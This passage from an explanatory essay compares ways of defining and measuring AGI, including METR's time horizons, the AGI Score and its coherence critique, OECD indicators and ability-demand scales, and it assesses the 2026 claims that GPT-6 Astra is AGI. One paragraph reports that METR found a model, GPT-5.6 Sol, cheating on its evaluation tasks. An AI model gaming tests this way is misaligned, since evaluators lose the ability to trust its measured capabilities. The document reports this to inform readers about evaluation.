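| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing an app |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

The time limit applies only to the people, and Ngo ignores how long the AI runs and how many copies of it there are. He stops at a year because people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't require knowing the whole. To describe systems beyond human level, he adds the number of people to the scale. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t, so the scale can include an organization of a stated size. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all 8 billion people working together for a year.

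Ngo chose time because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is very difficult, even for people. The longer a language model works, the further it gets from anything in its training data, and training on long tasks takes more computing power and time. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs.

Readers of the post objected that t leaves out preparation. A chess grandmaster who thinks for one second could easily beat GPT-4, but only because of years of practice. Another reader noted that learning a profession can take more than a year, so a system that could do every existing job but learn no new one would still fall short of people, a weakness Ledger shares.

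A third difficulty is that tasks of the same length can differ greatly. One commenter contrasted summarizing a 10,000-page book with spending a month developing a new kind of laser sensor, which he thought language models would never manage. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. So far, AI has mastered them at widely spaced times. Ngo lists making a novel scientific discovery as a one-month task, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while agents were still failing at many tasks of a few hours.

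### How METR computes a time horizon

METR has a test, which Ngo's definition lacked, though it covers only a narrow range of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a five-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

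In January 2026, METR introduced a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, using software that gives it tools.

METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the probability of success is

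p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% horizon and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of h and k that best match the model's successes and failures.

If h is one hour and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

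For real models the drop can be larger. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The factor of 5.5 between them corresponds to a k of about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at roughly 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly. Still, the two-hour figure is a poor guide for an employer who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred.

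A model may consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Length therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for AI.

### The latest figures

In January 2026, METR revised its task set and estimated a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from under 3 hours to over 12. Horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, mostly because the tasks had changed.

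By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cheating made horizons even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. R&D World reports that Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

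METR added much longer tasks for its November update, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

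The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were consistently too long or too short by the usual difference between one person and another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

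Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

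### What hours measure and what they miss

A time horizon is a number, so forecasters can extrapolate it and later check whether they were right. It also measures progress within a role. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 can both act as agents, so OpenAI's scale puts them at the same stage, but GPT-4 managed tasks of a few minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 managed tasks of several hours.

A system with a long horizon in METR's tests isn't necessarily a t-AGI. Ngo's definition requires a system to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, while METR's horizon is based on a 50% chance of completing tasks from a few technical fields. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a week-long horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in another field.

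METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and software can score them. The people who set the human times know as little about the project as a new hire would. In November, METR added tasks that need judgment, and models did worse. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful, although the newest models came closer to producing a useful one than models from a year before.

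According to internal company figures, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Under METR's formula, these figures give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But they suggest that agents can get much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

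Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task. An expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's outsiders, so a two-hour task inside OpenAI might count as 20 hours on METR's scale. Even after a tenfold correction, the projected horizons would still be three or four times too long.

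In OpenAI's figures, the success rate depends more on the kind of work than on its length. It was 11 percentage points lower for tasks of four to eight hours than for tasks of two to four hours, and 54 points lower for writing code for serving models than for monitoring a training run.

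## Scores and ability profiles

OpenAI's agents did far better at some kinds of work than at others of the same length. One response is to test each ability separately, as psychologists have long done with people. The results can be reported as a single score, which is easy to compare, or as a profile, which shows each ability separately.

### A percentage for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests now follow.

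Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding test scores that rise and fall together. Suppose people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on other verbal tests, but their scores on shape puzzles are much harder to predict. A psychologist would infer that the verbal tests depend on one ability and the puzzles on another. The theory arranges such abilities in three layers. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, belong to a smaller number of broad ones, such as visual processing, and general intelligence is at the top.

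Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score". They divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. For example, induction, the skill of working out a rule from examples, is worth 4 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100% and counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
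|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
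| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories, for avoiding made-up facts, and for a card-sorting test in which the player has to work out an unstated rule from feedback on each guess. Ledger, the imaginary system that can't learn, would also get zero for storing new memories and could score at most 90% overall.

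Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models, and 57% is a poor guide to successors such as GPT-6.2 Astra. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, because developers would first have to solve several hard problems, including made-up facts and continual learning.

The definition describes tasks with examples but has no fixed exam. Graders can use the best tests available and reword any question that a model may have seen in training. This makes the score harder to game but also less exact. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals, so a difference of a few points between two models could come from a more generous grader.

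It is also unclear how a typical college graduate would score. A score of 100% means mastering everything on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people.

### What an average hides

Suppose system A scores 60 on all ten abilities, while system B scores 65 on nine of them and 15 on the tenth. Both average 60. But if the tenth ability is remembering what happened yesterday, an employer would probably find B much harder to work with.

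In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an average lets exceptional strength in one ability make up for a severe weakness in another. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, which he calls coherence. A geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product, comes closer to this idea. B's geometric mean is about 56, while A's is still 60. The strictest method is to take the lowest score, which gives A 60 and B 15.

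All three methods are cases of one formula, the generalized mean. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ, it is

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter again, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Instead of choosing one value, Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. The table shows this coherence score for A and B, along with his results for the two real models. He starts from 58% for GPT-5, not 57%.

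| Method | System A | System B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 60 | 60 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 60 | 56 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would normally make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a millionth of a full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing each zero with a thousandth instead would raise it to about 31, although no memory test could measure the difference between the two replacement values.

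The same zero accounts for most of the gap between GPT-5's average of 58 and its coherence score of 24. When Fourati raises the model's memory storage score from 0 to 30 and changes nothing else, the ordinary average rises by only 3 points, but the coherence score under his formula more than doubles, to about 55.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the 24% his measure gives the model than to 58%. His 7% for GPT-4 is likewise close to the model's 6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and a benchmark's designers can raise or lower scores by changing how hard the questions are.

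Coherence also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities, because with fine enough divisions every machine and every person will score zero on some part. GPT-4 got full marks on four of the five parts of general knowledge and none on the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average for the domain is 80, but Fourati calculates a geometric mean of 6. The same method lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70 to 19, or to 5 if all the parts have equal weight.

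A deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing. Her geometric mean and her lowest score would both be zero, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues similarly think that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Fourati's argument is stronger for abilities that other abilities depend on. He cites evidence that limits on working memory and processing speed hold back people's reasoning and learning. Similarly, a system that can't store what it learns has to start every task from scratch.

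A system can partly make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers compensating for missing memory by giving a model a very long record of earlier work to reread. This takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. An ordinary average therefore overstates how well one ability can substitute for another, while using the lowest score understates it. The best rule would depend on how well abilities substitute for one another in machines, which neither paper measures.

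Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that their total score could mislead. They write that a system that scores 90% but has no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain as well. Fourati also thinks that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

### Profiles in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues do not give a total score. They divide cognition into ten faculties, eight of which they consider basic building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

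This list emphasizes schooling less than the AGI Score does. General knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing account for 30% of the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues treat them as parts of broader faculties. They also leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it on every task, since a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

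To build a profile, testers give the system a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them, and an outside party checks both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults then does the same tasks. For each faculty, the testers work out the system's percentile in this sample and how uncertain that figure is. The figure is uncertain partly because an AI system can give very different answers when testers repeat the same task.

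Even without a total score, the results still have to be combined. Burnell and colleagues think that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty clearly lacks human generality, which amounts to judging it by its lowest score. If "lags behind" means scoring below the median person, most people would fail too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, still only one person in eleven would pass.

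The paper by Burnell and colleagues has no results for real systems, only profiles of three hypothetical ones. They say existing tests are inadequate because many are public and some faculties have hardly any tests. In March 2026 they announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the prize for executive functions with a teammate. The contest therefore produced tests that could be used in a profile, but a full profile also needs the human sample and tests of the other five faculties.

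### The OECD's indicators

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that also compares people's skills across countries, has rated existing AI. In June 2025 it released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that each cover one area of ability and have five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do in that area. The technical report includes a draft scale for consciousness, but the OECD left it out of the beta version.

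The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best AI of November 2024 at level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates the same AI at level 2 for social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence.

The ratings cluster in the middle because the OECD's experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels of each scale and what was still difficult for it at the upper levels. A 3 for language and a 3 for vision therefore don't mean that AI is equally close to human ability in both. To reach a level, AI must reliably show most of the abilities in that level's description. Language models only just reached level 3 for language, because they reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn as they went along. In areas with few formal tests, such as creativity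 and social interaction, the experts relied more on their own judgment.

Each of the OECD's ratings describes the best technology in its area. That technology differs between areas, so no single system has the whole profile. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, was at level 3 for creativity, while language models were typically at level 2. Chatbots and Sony's robot dog AIBO were both at level 2 for social interaction. Chatbots remember conversations well but have no body, and AIBO can't solve difficult problems.

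The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Nine specialized machines could each reach level 5 on one scale without any of them being general, so the benchmark would make sense only if a single system had to reach level 5 on every scale. That system would need a robot body, which most definitions of AGI don't require.

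The OECD acknowledges other inconsistencies. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. On the knowledge scale, AI stops making up facts only at level 5, but at level 3 of the metacognition scale it can already critically evaluate what it knows.

The ratings are also old. In late 2024 the experts judged early reasoning models still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. They left AI agents released in 2025 for the next edition. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026 and says a full version will follow once it has collected feedback and worked out a system for regular updates.

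### Whether tests for people work on machines

Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues and the OECD all draw on research into human abilities. But a test that measures an ability in a person may measure something else in a machine. For example, the AGI Score includes identifying the missing letter in "do_r". An adult who can't do this probably can't read. GPT-4 got no points for this skill but full marks for writing, a combination that would be very strange in a person. This happens because language models process text as tokens, not letters. Burnell and colleagues therefore treat text perception as a separate sense that people don't have, since people take in text through sight or touch.

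Tests of working memory can also mislead. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for remembering and rearranging short pieces of text, although GPT-5 is much better with long documents. Most people struggle to hold a dozen digits in mind, so each extra digit someone recalls is informative about their memory. A language model can consult everything in its input again at each step, so a short list hardly tests it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, consider "working memory" and "processing speed" uninformative concepts for AI, yet the two make up a fifth of the AGI Score.

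Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated in known ways. Factor analysis found those patterns in people, and machines may not share them. Zhou and colleagues point out that when researchers applied factor analysis to language models, the factors changed within a few months as new models came out.

Burnell and colleagues want to test a system together with its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns, because people use the two together. But if the system looks up the date of a battle online, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. Giving the human sample the same tools, as they propose, would make the comparison fairer, but the question still wouldn't test memory.

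These problems affect some conclusions more than others. If a model can't recall an address its user mentioned that morning, the user has to repeat it, whatever the reason for the failure. But the failure doesn't show that the model has the other problems of a person with amnesia. To draw conclusions about untested tasks, researchers need evidence that machines' scores on one set of tasks predict their success on another. Burnell and colleagues say this work still needs to be done for their ten faculties.

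### Rating tasks as well as systems

Zhou and colleagues designed their method to make such predictions. They rate every test question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, according to how much of each ability it demands. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty, which are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it.

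One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about false beliefs. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it requires realizing that she still believes it is in the basket. The puzzle might demand level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, using written descriptions of each level. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on shared ratings, which GPT-4o's ratings matched closely.

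A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other ability. This resembles METR's 50% time horizon, but uses levels of demand instead of hours. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If testers added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

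In the 2026 *Nature* version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues use the scales to explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. They examine a small DeepSeek model on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark where a typical question has demands of only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. It scored 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, which consists of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 or 5. Researchers who used only one of these benchmarks could therefore conclude either that the model reasons well or that it can barely reason at all, depending on which they chose.

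The other two benchmarks show the effect of knowledge. The model scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy but 59.1% on GPQA, a science benchmark that requires less reasoning but a lot of knowledge of natural and applied science.

Comparing a system's abilities with a task's demands avoids much of the argument about averages, because it doesn't require choosing a value of p. System B's score of 15 on its weakest ability doesn't matter for a task that doesn't use that ability, but System B will probably fail a task that relies on it.

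Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical model for each system to predict from a question's ratings whether the system will answer it correctly. Microsoft, one of the organizations behind the project, reports in its article *ADeLe* that the predictions are about 88% accurate on new tasks for systems such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the systems succeeded, because if a system gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success would be 80% accurate. More convincingly, the ratings gave better predictions than rival methods that use the text of the questions directly, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

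*Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses the ratings on 16 of the scales to select a small set of questions that can stand in for a large benchmark, which makes testing cheaper.

Zhou and colleagues have so far applied the scales only to text. Their benchmarks contain few difficult questions about physical space or other people's minds, so the estimates of those abilities are based on less evidence. The predictions are also about single questions, and a profile that predicts exam answers well might not predict whether an agent can finish a week-long project. The scales don't include a level at which a system becomes AGI, though an employer deciding which tasks to give a system wouldn't need one.

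## Whether AGI should be a threshold, a set of levels or no label at all

The term "AGI" still affects investment and news coverage, though an employer who matches systems to tasks doesn't need it. In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the industry said that AGI had arrived. Researchers could now test their rival definitions on a real model.

### The claims for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on the model as the first AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He personally thought that OpenAI had reached AGI but left readers to decide (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration,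 Brockman said that no contract depended on the term any longer and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI did not claim in its written launch materials that it had reached AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

Four days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". He had already announced its arrival in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. The investor Marc Andreessen also thought AGI came before Astra, and in TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* he credits three models from different companies with reaching it at about the same time in the first half of 2026. Brockman replied to Huang that the AGI era was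 beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played down the question two days before the launch, in a podcast interview that Sources' *Trailer* dates to September 1. Information Age quotes him calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He added that it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance. He had been saying similar things for a year, and Fortune (2025) quotes him calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

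Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. He called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

### How the definitions rate Astra

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a group linked to the main research conference on AGI, compared the model with tests researchers had proposed over the previous 76 years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition, test or standard of evidence in Brockman's or Huang's statements.

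The proposed tests differ widely. Turing's test needs only typed conversation. The "coffee test" requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* says this test is often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten varied tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

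Nobody had given Astra many of these tests. For the Turing test, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 experiment in which people talked for five minutes with both another person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They picked the model more often than not. The assumption that Astra would do at least as well is reasonable but unconfirmed.

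Another complication was that OpenAI had several strong systems. Within days of the launch, the company disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said it had produced the proposed proof with an internal model more capable than Astra, then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The AGI Society therefore warned against crediting one model with the work of several. The OECD's composite ratings raise the same difficulty.

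The consultancy Forrester has its own four-stage scale: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* places current AI at the first stage. The table applies this and other definitions to Astra.

| Definition or test | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | The language models of 2023 already qualified |
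| Turing's test | Probably yes | An earlier GPT model passed a version of it |
| Forrester's first stage | Yes | It requires only supervised work within one domain |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No | Marcus counts one or two successes |
| Coffee test | No | Astra has no body |
| DeepMind's Level 2 | Undecided | There is no agreed list of tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Nobody has compared Astra with people across most paid work |
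| "Generally smarter than humans" | Undecided | The phrase doesn't specify which humans or which tasks |
| AGI Score of 100% | Undecided | Hendrycks and colleagues scored only two older models |
| Human efficiency at learning | Undecided | ARC Prize does not treat success on its games as proof |

Two of the three favorable verdicts would also apply to models released well before Astra. The clearest unfavorable verdict comes from Marcus and Brundage's test. Its ten tasks include writing Pulitzer-worthy books and Oscar-worthy screenplays, so hardly any human would succeed at eight of them.

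Business Standard splits OpenAI's own definition of AGI, set out in its charter, into two requirements, breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to do that work without constant direction. Astra had improved at both. It completed 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor had completed 65.7% and taken 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with many steps. These scores measure what the model can finish, but the charter requires a comparison with people, and a 41% success rate could be better or worse than a typical office worker's.

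OpenAI's GDPval, a test covering economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, comes closer. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that OpenAI left it out of both Astra's launch announcement and its safety documentation. The newsletter concedes that the omission proves little, and that even a high score would not settle the matter, because GDPval consists of one-off tasks, while a job lasts for months. Still, Brockman welcomed the AGI era without showing that Astra met the definition OpenAI had published eight years earlier, and Legg doubted that it did.

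Two academics told Information Age why they rejected the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was sure that an eight-year-old could do trivial things that Astra would fail at. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney did not think Astra had achieved AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it against. Her reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

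### A date to plan around

People who want a threshold can accept all of this and answer that decisions still need one. People mature gradually, for example, but a country has to decide who may vote, and a minimum age works for that. Similarly, a government planning how many accountants to train over the next twenty years wants to know roughly when machines will be able to do accounting and most other office work. Forecasters need a threshold too, because a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 is meaningful only if people can agree in 2028 on whether it has arrived.

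A voting age works as a threshold because birth certificates record people's birthdays, but no such record exists for the arrival of AGI. Huang alone has announced it twice, six months apart. Someone scoring old forecasts could reasonably record the arrival date as 2023, March 2026 or "not yet".

Small changes in wording can also move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Both dates now look late because AI has advanced so quickly, but a 69-year gap between such similar descriptions is too large to help anyone plan a training program.

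A forecaster can avoid the trouble by naming a narrower event, such as the first AI to succeed at 80% of the tasks that take a professional accountant a week. That is a good threshold because people could check when it was reached, and it doesn't need the word "AGI". The argument from planning is therefore a good reason to use thresholds, but a much weaker reason to have one called AGI.

### Risks that come first

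Astra also illustrates the best argument for levels, which is that abilities develop unevenly and some become dangerous long before a system is good at everything. According to Axios, it was the first model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Yet Astra failed at more than half of the workflows on the automation test. A regulator who planned to act only once AGI arrived would still have been debating what counts as AGI when Astra received its "critical" rating.

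Levels also avoid giving human ability special importance. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", because there is no reason to think people are as intelligent as anything can be. Matching human ability is the main event if AGI is a threshold, but it is only one level among many on a scale, where higher levels may matter more.

But the cybersecurity example supports rating individual dangerous skills rather than general capability. OpenAI acted on a rating for one such skill, as DeepMind plans to do. An overall level can fail to reflect a dangerous skill as easily as a threshold can.

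Having several sets of AGI levels creates confusion because they define the same terms differently. For Forrester, a "competent" AGI can work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. For Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, a Competent AGI does at least as well as half of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. A system that only just met Forrester's description would count as narrow AI on DeepMind's scale. A manager who reads that competent AGI has arrived in Forrester's sense might therefore think that a system has reached DeepMind's Level 2, when the claim was much more modest.

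### Whether AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their 2023 claim that AGI had arrived on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to a much wider range of abilities. A person with brain damage, by contrast, can lose the ability to understand words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. In a language model, he says, language and reasoning are not cleanly separated. The model can also use other software for tasks it does poorly.

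On this view, the first language models to speak fluently were general but not very good, just as the Wright brothers' first airplane was an airplane even though its first flight lasted twelve seconds. Agüera y Arcas thinks many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness, and so keep looking for something the term did not originally require.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues made a related case in *Nature* in 2026. They see no good reason to demand that a machine be free of mistakes or expert in everything, because no person is either and we still regard people as generally intelligent. Their argument is partly about consistency, since we usually credit a stranger with general intelligence after a short conversation, and language models have by now provided far more evidence than that.

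Goertzel is not persuaded. He has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection is weak, because a machine that could do whatever Goertzel can do, but faster, would be AGI under almost any definition. His case therefore depends on the missing creative spark, which is much harder to test.

A better reply to the appeal to consistency is that human abilities go together in ways that a machine's may not. A stranger who can explain a contract can almost certainly remember tomorrow what we told her today, but GPT-5 could explain the contract without being able to remember the conversation the next day. Treating people and machines alike would mean asking for equally good evidence about the abilities we haven't seen, which takes many more tests for a machine.

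Even if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right about what "AGI" means, their usage makes the term less informative. If the chatbots of 2023 were AGI, then the arrival of AGI did not mean that machines could hold most jobs or break into secure networks. People who worry about those capabilities would need another name for them.

### Dropping the term

Perhaps researchers should stop using the term AGI, since it can apply to a chatbot from 2023 and still not apply to a model that beats people at unfamiliar games. In 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. They argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about values, such as whose work a machine should do and who should benefit. They would prefer researchers to state specific goals and let more people help choose them. In Science News'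 *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, similarly warns that a focus on imminent AGI could obscure the effects AI is already having.

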